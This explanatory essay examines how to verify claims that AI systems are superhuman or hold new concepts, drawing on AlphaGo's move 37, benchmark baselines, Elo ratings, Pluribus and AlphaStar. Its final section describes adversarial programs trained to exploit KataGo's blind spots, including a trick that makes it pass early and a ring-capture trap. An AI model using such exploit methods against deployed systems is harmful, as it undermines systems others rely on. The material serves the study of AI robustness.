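# Verifying claims of superhuman AI performance and novel machine concepts

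## The two claims and the terms needed to check them

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. People still discuss the 37th move of the second game as an example of two things an AI system might do: outplay every human, and hold an idea that humans lacked. The two claims need different evidence, but because one surprising win seems to support both, people often treat evidence for one as if it settled the other.

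### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo played black in the second game, on 10 March. With 36 stones on the board, it placed the next one on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth, a move called a shoulder hit. Shoulder hits are ordinary closer to the edge, but one on the fifth line goes against what players learn. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes the proverb that the third line is for territory and the fourth is for influence over the rest of the board. A fifth-line shoulder hit lets the opponent build along the fourth line, and most players would have thought that gave away too much.

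The move confused people watching. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9 dan) professional commentating in English, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking it had been entered wrongly, according to a viewer in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*. Others suspected a glitch, according to Quartz's *It’s not a human move*. Google Arts & Culture quotes one commentator as saying, "I think we're seeing an original move." Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, and he resigned after move 211. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, he later said that he had thought of the program as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind.

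Google wrote after the match that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The number came from AlphaGo's policy network, which was first trained to predict the moves of strong players on an internet Go server and could give a probability to each possible move in any position. There were 325 empty points on the board at the time, so a player choosing at random would have played move 37 about thirty times as often as the estimate implies. Estimates this low are normal for a model of sensible play, because most of the board is usually a bad place to put a stone. The figure measures only how unusual the move looked, so a brilliant move and a silly one could get the same estimate. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, acknowledges in the exhibition text from Google Arts & Culture that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, and that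 a move is only creative if it also works. The figure also doesn't show that the idea was beyond human players, since Google gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost.

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls AlphaGo's move 37 decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Later Go programs give a less dramatic picture. In 2019, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* reported that KataGo, a freely available program, would have played one exchange of stones first and then the same move. In *what was so great about move 37*, KataGo's main developer adds that the move hardly changes the program's estimate of who is winning, that both players had other options about as good, and that Lee's reply was fine. These analyses deserve more weight than Hassabis's account because anyone can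 download KataGo and repeat them. On this evidence, move 37 was a very good move that startled the best players in the world but did not decide the game.

### The form of each claim

A performance claim has the form "system S beats group G on task T under conditions C". For the Seoul match, S is the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind ran that week, G is one man, and T is Go on the full-sized board. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) lists the conditions: no handicap, Chinese rules, 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second, and two hours each, then three 60-second overtime periods.

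Each of the four terms matters. "AlphaGo is better than humans at Go" leaves out the conditions and generalizes from one opponent to all humans. Time pressure may well have made a difference in the second game. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan commentator, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a University at Buffalo page about the match, also says he stumbled for lack of time. AlphaGo still won, but the win is a result about Go at that speed. Superhuman performance, then, is performance on a stated task above that of a stated group of humans (the reference group) under stated conditions. How many games a verdict needs, and against whom, are separate questions.

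Checking a claim of superhuman performance does not require examining the program's internals, because a win counts the same whether the system found its moves by calculation, memory or an insight nobody else has had.

The other claim has the form "system S uses concept X, and no human has X". Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps whoever has it to solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, a person or an algorithm that has grasped what a beak is can use that concept to pick out birds. They represent what a machine knows as a set M and what humans know as an overlapping set H. The region of interest is M − H, the knowledge that the machine has and humans lack. They give move 37 as a well-known example that people still discuss in those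 terms.

But the move alone cannot establish that. Schut and colleagues name three ways a machine can outdo people: it may compute more, it may reason in a new way over knowledge that people already have, or it may have knowledge that people don't. They group the last two together as "super-human knowledge". The early chess engines won through computation, using human chess knowledge but examining far more continuations than any person could. Such an engine supports a strong claim about performance but not one about new concepts. The reverse is also possible, at least in principle, since a program could have found something that no human has found and still lose every game through blunders elsewhere.

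*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) tries to work out from AlphaGo's published design which of the three routes led to move 37. AlphaGo's search starts from the policy network's probabilities and adjusts them by an estimate of how well each move turns out. That estimate combines the output of a second network, the value network, which learned from AlphaGo's games against itself, with the results of quick simulated games, played to the end by a simpler policy that had learned from human positions. A move with such a low starting probability could be chosen only if its estimated value was very high. Bailey reasons that the high value must have come from self-play, because nothing in the human games would have taught it. This reconstruction is sensible, but it is an inference from the design rather than a measurement of anything inside the network.

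KataGo's developer reports that a recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. So a network can learn to propose the move without search, which counts against the idea that only massive calculation could find it. But KataGo is a different program with different training, so we can't infer from this figure what AlphaGo had learned by 2016. The developer also doubts that the move differs in kind from the surprising moves of human experts. On that view, AlphaGo's judgement was better than that of professionals in much the same way that theirs is better than that of amateurs.

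Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) are more inclined, though cautiously, to see a concept here. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they write that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept behind the move, a pattern it recognised on the board, and that people have yet to understand what it was. X therefore still had no description nine years after the match, and without one it is hard to say what would count as finding X in the network or in a person's mind.

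The claim "no human has X" holds only at a given date. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, was as puzzled as everyone else when AlphaGo played the move, but by his own account he saw after about ten seconds how it connected with the 18 black stones already in place. Understanding a move afterwards is less than having the idea beforehand, but people can learn new ideas quickly. Baker and Fan described an example a year after the match. Players had long thought it a mistake to invade a corner at the "3-3 point" early in the game, since the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo played the invasion but left out some of the textbook exchanges, which kept the corner and conceded less influence. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the new version in an official game, so the claim that no human had whatever idea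 lay behind it was weaker than it had been the year before.

### Benchmarks and baselines

Researchers can compare Go players by having them play each other and seeing who wins. Most tasks, such as answering medical questions or translating a contract, don't produce a winner, so researchers build a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Any system can take the benchmark, and researchers can then compare the scores.

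A benchmark score can't show how a system compares with humans until some humans have taken the same test. Suppose a system gets 90% on a set of questions for doctors. It has beaten doctors if they average 70%, but not if they average 97%. The measured score of a sample of the reference group is called the human baseline. Test conditions also affect the comparison. People may have had an hour and no reference books, while the system may have run inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

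Hewitt and colleagues point out that a benchmark measures only a system's output, not how the system produced it. Match results have the same limit. This is not a defect in a test of performance, but it means that no score can show that a system uses a particular concept.

### Inside the network

AlphaGo's two components were neural networks, and so are today's language models. A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The input, a Go position for instance, goes in as a list of numbers. A layer takes this list, forms weighted sums of its entries, applies a simple fixed function to each sum (replacing negative results with zero, say) and passes the new list to the next layer. If h₀ is the input, layer l computes

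hₗ = f(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ),

where f is the fixed function, and Wₗ and bₗ are the adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little until the outputs are good. The final list is the output. In AlphaGo's policy network that was a probability for each move, which narrowed down the moves worth considering, and in the value network it was an estimate of the chance of winning from the position, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains.

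A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given input. Researchers with access to a network can read every activation exactly, but they do not know how to interpret the numbers. The programmers never decided what each number should stand for, and Hewitt and colleagues remark that having the complete calculation is not the same as understanding it.

Sometimes a single number inside a network is informative. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found one, in a network trained on text, that tracked fairly well whether a passage was positive or negative in tone. Hewitt and colleagues warn that calling it a "sentiment neuron" makes it easy to assume that the machine's category is the same as the human one, when the two probably differ in ways nobody has mapped.

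More often researchers look for a pattern spread over many numbers. If a layer has d numbers, each input corresponds to a point in a space of d dimensions. A concept vector is a direction v in that space that researchers take to represent a concept. To see how strongly the concept is present for a given input, they multiply the activation by the vector entry by entry and add up the results:

score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d.

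In an invented example, a layer has three numbers and the vector v is (1, 2, 0). A position with activation (3, 1, 5) scores 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and one with activation (0, 0, 5) scores 0. If v stood for "the king is in danger", these scores would indicate danger in the first position but not the second.

All this assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Schut and colleagues, who rely on this assumption in their work on chess, call it strong but defend it because simple methods that look for directions have recovered a wide range of complex concepts from networks in several domains. They also acknowledge that they may miss concepts that a network represents in some other way. For example, suppose a property holds when exactly one of two numbers is 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) have it while (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not. No single direction captures this property, even though the two numbers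 fully determine it, because any direction that gives both (1, 0) and (0, 1) a higher score than (0, 0) gives (1, 1) a higher score still.

The vector also depends on the examples used to find it. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions about what a network represented. A direction that matches a concept is therefore some evidence that the network encodes the concept, but it takes further testing to learn whether the network uses the concept to choose its output.

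Research on machine concepts often uses two tools to find such directions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a property that humans have labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites activations as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features. In their usual form, both tools can miss a concept that the original network does not store as a direction.

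## Which humans a superhuman system must beat

"Superhuman" can mean better than the average adult, the average expert, the best individual alive, a team of experts, or experts using tools. These thresholds can be far apart, so a single score may meet some but not others.

### One score against five thresholds

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) put the average score of experts in the relevant fields at about 70% and the scores of strong language models at 85–88%. A system that scores 86% does better than the average expert and much better than an average adult, who would mostly be guessing and would get about 25%. It may still lose to the best experts, since some could score 90% even though the average is 70%.

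To see what a team might do, suppose that each expert has a 70% chance of getting any question right, that their mistakes are independent, and that a panel gets a question right when most of its members do. A panel of three is then right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or 78% of the time. A panel of five gets 84% and a panel of seven gets 87%, so the system beats five experts and narrowly loses to seven. Real panels would probably gain less from voting, because a question that fools one chemist is likely to fool others too, though they might gain something by talking it over.

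Tools make experts even harder to beat, and how much harder depends on the tool. If experts can consult the system itself, they can score 86% just by copying its answers. The system can then beat "experts with tools" only if they overrule its correct answers.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, combines two of these thresholds. Its developers recruited 24 people who had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. They paid each person to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two people attempted each task, with the same limits on computing and time and the same AI model to write their code. They had to plan the experiments and interpret the results without AI help. The expert baseline for each task is the best human attempt.

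The "best" human may be only the better of two people. On average, the best of n randomly drawn experts stands at percentile 100 × n/(n + 1) among all experts, so the better of two is at about the 67th percentile. If a different person sets the baseline on each task, though, a system that beats it every time has outdone a combination of several people's best work, which may be better than any one of them could do across all the tasks.

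Who counts as an expert also matters. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. In its human baseline, 74.4% of participants had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had bachelor's degrees. The benchmark's developers matched participants to questions in their own area, which probably matters at least as much as the degree. Participants also answered the questions a second time after reading background material, so a model could beat them in the first round but lose in the second. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks model developers to state at least how many people took part and what their qualifications were, which outsiders need to know to interpret a claim of "better than experts".

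### Percentiles of skilled adults

One way to set the threshold is to rank people by skill and see how high a system places. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) did this in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is roughly as capable as a person at most tasks. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4, "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional", mean reaching at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Level 5, "Superhuman", means outperforming everyone. The scheme has changed little since 2023, though level 4, "Exceptional" in a September 2025 revision, used to be called "Virtuoso".

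Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo at level 4, along with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They place the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, at level 5. They call these placements approximate, but the distinction makes sense. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players four games to one, which puts it far above the 99th percentile of Go players, but it could still lose to another player.

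From level 2 up, the percentiles cover only people who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. It is often unclear who counts as skilled, and the choice can move the threshold a long way. In a game with a million regular players, of whom the top 1,000 are professionals, the 99th percentile would be the player ranked 10,000th if everyone counts, but the player ranked tenth if only professionals count. A program could therefore be "Exceptional" when measured against all players and still lose to every professional.

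At the top level, Morris and colleagues count a system as outperforming all humans if it does something people cannot do at all. They suggest communicating with animals as a possible example. Humans have no scores on such a task, so a "Superhuman" rating there shows that the ability is new but not how good the system is at it.

### A representative sample of adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that included three of the same authors, proposes a different reference group. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, AI systems and a large sample of people would do the same tasks, with unpublished questions. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high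 school in the United States. A system's result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: one below the median on at least one of ten faculties, one above the median on all ten, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. The last would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. They add that even a representative sample probably won't capture the full range of human ability, so a 99th-percentile result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. Their scheme is still a proposal, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems.

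A sample like this suits abilities that everybody uses, such as attention or memory for recent events, but it sets a much lower bar for specialist knowledge. On an organic chemistry test, the 99th percentile of educated adults could well be someone with an ordinary chemistry degree, whom a research chemist would not call an expert. The same answers could put a system at the 99th percentile in this scheme and only the 50th in the 2023 scheme.

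Burnell and colleagues also say that people should at least have the same tools as the system. They want to evaluate a system with its built-in tools because that is the form people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which they compare to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. Giving people a search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

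### A scale for the whole population

Percentiles make large differences at the top look small. The step from the 99th percentile to the 99.99th takes us from one person in 100 to one in 10,000. Romero and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead, and their reference group is everyone alive. If p is the share of the world's population that would get a question right, the question's difficulty is

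L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, each step up the scale means that a tenth as many people succeed. A question that everyone can answer is at level 0. One that half of people can answer is at level 0.3, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2, because 10⁻² = 0.01. There are about eight billion people, so a question that only one of them could answer would be at about level 9.9. A question that nobody can answer has no level, because zero has no logarithm.

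Since nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, Romero and colleagues started with five sets of published results. Two come from the international school tests PISA, which 15-year-olds took in 2009, and TIMSS, which children aged roughly 9 to 14 took in 2003 and 2011. The third is ICAR, a free set of reasoning questions with an original sample of nearly 97,000 people, about three quarters of them in the United States. UK Biobank, a health study of people aged 40 to 69, supplied results from 168,415 people on a two-minute reasoning test. The smallest set, ReliabilityBench, has answers from 189 residents of Britain and the United States.

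Romero and colleagues then asked language models to convert each group's success rate into one for the whole world. In one example, the prompt gives the model a PISA question about walking speed and the percentage of students who got it right, which was 19%. The model must estimate the percentage for people worldwide, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, health and forgetting. If it answered 8%, the question would move from level 0.72 to level 1.10.

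To check the method, they gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which they already knew. The models' estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

These errors can be compared with those of a method that uses no language model and assumes that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup. On ICAR that assumption is off by 6.8 points on average, so the models clearly helped. On TIMSS it is off by 12.9 points, and two of the models did slightly better while three did worse. All five were also worse than the unadjusted success rates at ranking the questions by difficulty. The two sets of figures don't average over exactly the same groups, so small gaps may mean nothing, but there is little sign that the models helped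 on TIMSS.

Even good results on this check would not show that the language model can estimate success rates for the whole world's population. Everyone in the samples had taken the test, and each subgroup was part of the sample whose success rate the model had to predict. Few or no infants, adults who never went to school or people with dementia appear in these datasets. The model has to extrapolate to them, and there is nothing to compare its estimates with.

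The TIMSS results suggest that this problem is serious. Romero and colleagues sorted countries by how well the models had done and found two groups. In one, mostly Western countries such as the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between the models' estimates and the real results was about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02. They see this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. But a correlation of 0.02 means that the estimates were nearly useless for predicting which questions children in those countries would find hard, and most people live outside the countries where the method worked.

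Romero and colleagues defend the scale by comparing it with units such as the metre, which people also chose by convention. They argue that once a scale exists, any group can be placed on it, whether students, experts or AI systems. This defence is fair if the scale is used only to compare two systems. But to claim that a system can do what only one person in 1,000 can, the estimate of p has to be right.

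The base is also a problem, because the best-fitting value varies widely between kinds of demand. A language model had first used written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. When Romero and colleagues compared these ratings with the estimated success rates, the best-fitting base was about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need, about 5 for knowledge, and 1.6 for comprehension. With these bases, level 3 means one person in about 33,000 for volume but one in four for comprehension. For social reasoning, the fitted line showed questions rated harder as easier, probably because there were too few of them. The success rates are themselves language-model estimates, so any errors in them carry over to the bases.

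### Why the top of the distribution is hard to measure

It takes only a few people to show that a system is better than the median expert, but hundreds to show that it beats the top 1%. Suppose a system in fact beats just 99% of experts. A randomly drawn expert then loses to it with probability 0.99, and n of them all lose with probability 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that it beats more than 99%, we need enough wins in a row that such a run would happen less than 5% of the time if the claim were false:

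0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The system therefore has to beat 299 experts without a loss. If it loses once, it has to beat 472 out of 473. The same calculation gives 5 straight wins for the median, 29 for the 90th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th. At the same level of confidence, beating two experts out of two shows only that a system is better than about 22% of experts. Beating 24 out of 24, the number *TasteVal* recruited, would show that it is better than about 88%.

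All of this assumes that the experts are a random draw from their profession, which is hard to arrange. Researchers recruit people who answer advertisements or belong to their own networks, and the best surgeon in a country is unlikely to have time to take part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose it if, for instance, all their experts came from one research group. A larger sample does not fix this, because testing 299 volunteers from the middle of a profession reveals very little about how its best members perform.

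The calculation also leaves out the chance that a second test would reverse a comparison. A person who scores 81 today might score 85 next week, and Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. Among the top scorers, whose scores are close together and may be near full marks, a few badly worded questions can decide who comes first.

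A stricter standard would require a system to match the best person in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered this and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. An average stabilizes as more people take a test, whereas a maximum depends on one person's score and can only go up. The best person in a sample is also unlikely to be among the best in the world. A representative sample of 10,000 adults would almost certainly include none of the world's 100 strongest mathematicians.

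Random sampling therefore can't establish that a system outperforms all humans, as level 5 requires. Someone has to find the best people and persuade them to take part. In chess and Go, ratings and tournament results already show who the best players are, but contract lawyers have no world rankings.

### The case against a human yardstick

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, think that contests between AI systems and people steer research in the wrong direction. They write that researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when a system working alone passes a human baseline. They argue that this encourages companies to build replacements for workers instead of tools that make people more productive, and that such replacements can depress wages and increase inequality. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve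 with the system than without it.

They also argue that solo scores miss much of what makes a system useful, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and adapting to what someone wants. They cite 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues, in which maximising a model's solo accuracy could worsen results when people used it, because people struggled to predict what it would do. This half of their case seems better supported to me, since it gives a concrete reason why a high solo score might not carry over to a team. The economic half is more speculative because it relies on general theory about technologies that replace or complement labour, and on the assumption that benchmarks strongly influence what companies build.

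As a first experiment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing four conditions on real problems from open-source software projects: a programmer alone, an AI system alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The first condition is a human baseline, so researchers still have to choose which humans to test. The choice is harder here because people differ in how well they work with AI, which Kulveit and colleagues call a particularly important confounding variable. They would keep tests of AI systems alone as a first stage that needs few resources, and say that these tests answer a different question from tests of teams.

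Some tasks don't suit a contest with people because they have no agreed right answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as morality, irony and social situations. The participants' answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time on average. A system that always gave the official answer would score about 30 points higher than the average participant, but this would show only that it agrees with the people who wrote the answers.

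The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people need a reference point they understand. Romero and colleagues criticize most existing human baselines, but still think comparison with humans is essential for judging which jobs AI could automate and for explaining risks to policymakers and the public, who have some intuition about what people can do. Some safety thresholds also refer directly to people. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, both Anthropic and OpenAI regard a system that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk. A test of how well researchers work with such a system would not show whether it could do the job without them.

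## Games and what a record of wins proves

Games like chess and Go give the clearest comparisons between people and machines. Rankings identify the best humans, and because they play directly against the program, no separate human baseline is needed. Both sides follow the same rules, which also determine the winner, so nobody has to grade an answer. Professionals usually have money and a reputation at stake, whereas a volunteer answering test questions may not try very hard.

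### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that chess federations use. If player A has rating R_a and player B has rating R_b, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose A has a rating of 2,800 and B has 2,600. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, so E = 1/(1 + 0.316) = 0.76, and A should score about 7.6 points in ten games. After each game a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant, often 10 for top chess players. Beating B would earn A 2.4 points, and losing would cost 7.6.

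The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. If everybody's rating went up by 1,000 points, every prediction would stay the same, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the other players in the pool. If engines only play each other, an engine rated 3,500 isn't necessarily stronger than a human rated 2,800, because the two scales have different zero points. Some of the engines have to play people to put both groups on the same scale.

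An AI's estimated human rating can vary widely with the program used to link human and machine ratings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tried to estimate the human rating of a copy of AlphaZero that had never played a person, using older programs whose strength against humans was roughly known. Linking through GnuGo gave 3,174, which would put the copy among the world's top 300 players. Linking through Pachi gave 3,419 or 3,813, depending on its settings, when the top human had 3,845. A third estimate, based on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, made the copy slightly stronger than Lee, but only on the assumption that Lee would play as well with one second of thinking time as with two hours.

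The lowest and highest of the three numerical estimates are 639 points apart. By the Elo formula, a player with the higher rating would score about 97.5% against one with the lower. Wang and colleagues warn that the figures are unreliable when the gap between two programs is very large. They also warn that all the figures rest on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C.

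### Chess and Go

Garry Kasparov played two six-game matches against IBM's Deep Blue under tournament time limits. He won the first 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. An upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The score was level before the last game, which Kasparov lost in 19 moves. IBM's engineers could adjust the program between games, while Kasparov had no recent Deep Blue games to study. IBM retired the machine without a third match. Over the 12 games, Kasparov scored 6½ points to the computer's 5½.

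The 1997 match was an achievement, but it showed only that a computer could beat the world champion over six games, not that the computer was clearly better. In 2002 the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with another program, Deep Fritz. Programs on ordinary desktop computers won decisively in 2005 and 2006, and there have been no major matches between humans and computers since.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee is more lopsided, but five games are still very few. If the two had been exactly equal, with each game an independent coin toss, AlphaGo would have won at least four of the five with probability

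(5 + 1)/2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 0.19.

A result like this would therefore happen almost one time in five if the players were equally strong. The exact 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning a game against Lee runs from 28% to 99.5%. The best estimate is that AlphaGo was 241 Elo points stronger, but the interval extends from 161 points weaker to more than 900 points stronger.

Later results settled the matter for later versions of the program. Around New Year 2017, one of them won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, which puts the lower end of the same kind of interval for its win rate at 94%. Those games were much faster than the ones in Seoul, which probably favoured the program. But in May 2017 the program also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 at a slower pace.

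AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and DeepMind tested it only against other programs. Its main published chess match was 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours for each side and 15 more seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57.5%, or an advantage of about 52 Elo points. An earlier 100-game match gave each side a fixed minute per move, and critics objected that this prevented Stockfish from spending more time on difficult positions. In shogi, AlphaZero won about 91% of its games against the program Elmo. In Go, it won 60 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee.

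None of these opponents was human, so the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman depends on how those programs would do against people. In chess we can safely infer that the program would win, because engines weaker than that version of Stockfish had been beating champions for more than a decade.

### Luck in poker

A professional can lose a poker session to an amateur because of bad cards, so a poker match needs far more hands than a chess match needs games. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, against professionals who had each won at least a million dollars at the game. In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five of 13 professionals at a time. The professionals shared $50,000 based on their performance. Every player began each hand with the same number of chips, so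 nobody could use earlier winnings to pressure the others.

The researchers also adjusted the results for luck, with a method called AIVAT. It uses an estimate V of how much a situation is worth to the program. Each time chance intervenes, for example when the dealer turns over a card, the method subtracts the difference between V for the card that came and the average V over all cards that could have come:

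adjusted winnings = winnings − Σ (V after the actual card − average V over possible cards).

If a strong hand is worth two big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) more than an average one, and Pluribus wins three big blinds with it, the adjusted result is a win of one big blind. These corrections average out to zero over many hands, whatever estimate the researchers use. A poor estimate removes less of the luck, but it doesn't favour either side. The researchers said the method let them use about a tenth of the hands they would otherwise have needed.

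After adjustment, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The usual 95% interval is about 48 ± 49, which just includes zero, although a one-sided test gave a probability of 0.028 for a result this good from a program that was no better than its opponents. Without the adjustment, the standard error would have been about √10 times as large, or 79, which is too large for 10,000 hands to show much. In a second experiment, two well-known professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the two results are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals on average, but they leave the size of its advantage uncertain.

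### Speed and sight in StarCraft II

In the video game StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time. Human players have to click on units to control them, and they see only the part of the map the camera shows. A program that can issue commands directly and see every visible part of the map at once may therefore win through dexterity and attention, without better strategy.

The main objection to the first results of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was that the playing conditions favored it. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games used the same map and only one of the three playable races, which wasn't the race Wünsch normally played. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent, but during battles it issued commands in short, very fast and precise bursts. It also didn't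 have to move a camera to see different parts of the map. In January 2019 Komincz played one more game, against a version that had to move the camera, and won.

One game can't show that the camera made the difference, especially since the new version had trained for less time. DeepMind replied that this version was almost as strong as the old one on its internal ratings. But those ratings came from AlphaStar agents playing each other, so they couldn't show how much the camera restriction mattered against people.

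DeepMind then gave the next version a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, restrictions that Wünsch approved. In 2019 it played anonymously on the game's public European server, about 30 games with each race, against people who had agreed to the experiment but didn't know which opponent was the program. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. This is better evidence than the ten straight wins because the conditions were fairer and the opponents more varied. But it supports a more modest claim, since the remaining 0.2% included the best players in the world.

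### A program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

In all these matches the opponents were trying to play well. Wang and colleagues instead trained programs only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Visits per move measure how much KataGo searches, and at one visit its network plays without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is as strong as a weak professional at one visit and better than any human at more than 128 visits.

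The attacker trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its internal numbers. Because the attacker began by playing at random and would have lost every game against the full program, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that used more search.

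The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, so the game ended before KataGo had captured stray enemy stones in its territory. Under the computer rules in use, territory containing those stones didn't count. Two people playing by ordinary human custom would have agreed that the stones were dead and removed them, so these wins are weak evidence of skill at Go. The trick also stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then blocked it by preventing KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second attacker.

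The second attacker found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group, as any competent player would, but its network usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move.

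The attacker needed about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The blocking rule wasn't responsible for its success, since Wang and colleagues got these results after removing it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made its losing mistake at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight at 500,000. But the attacker also learned to set longer traps. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

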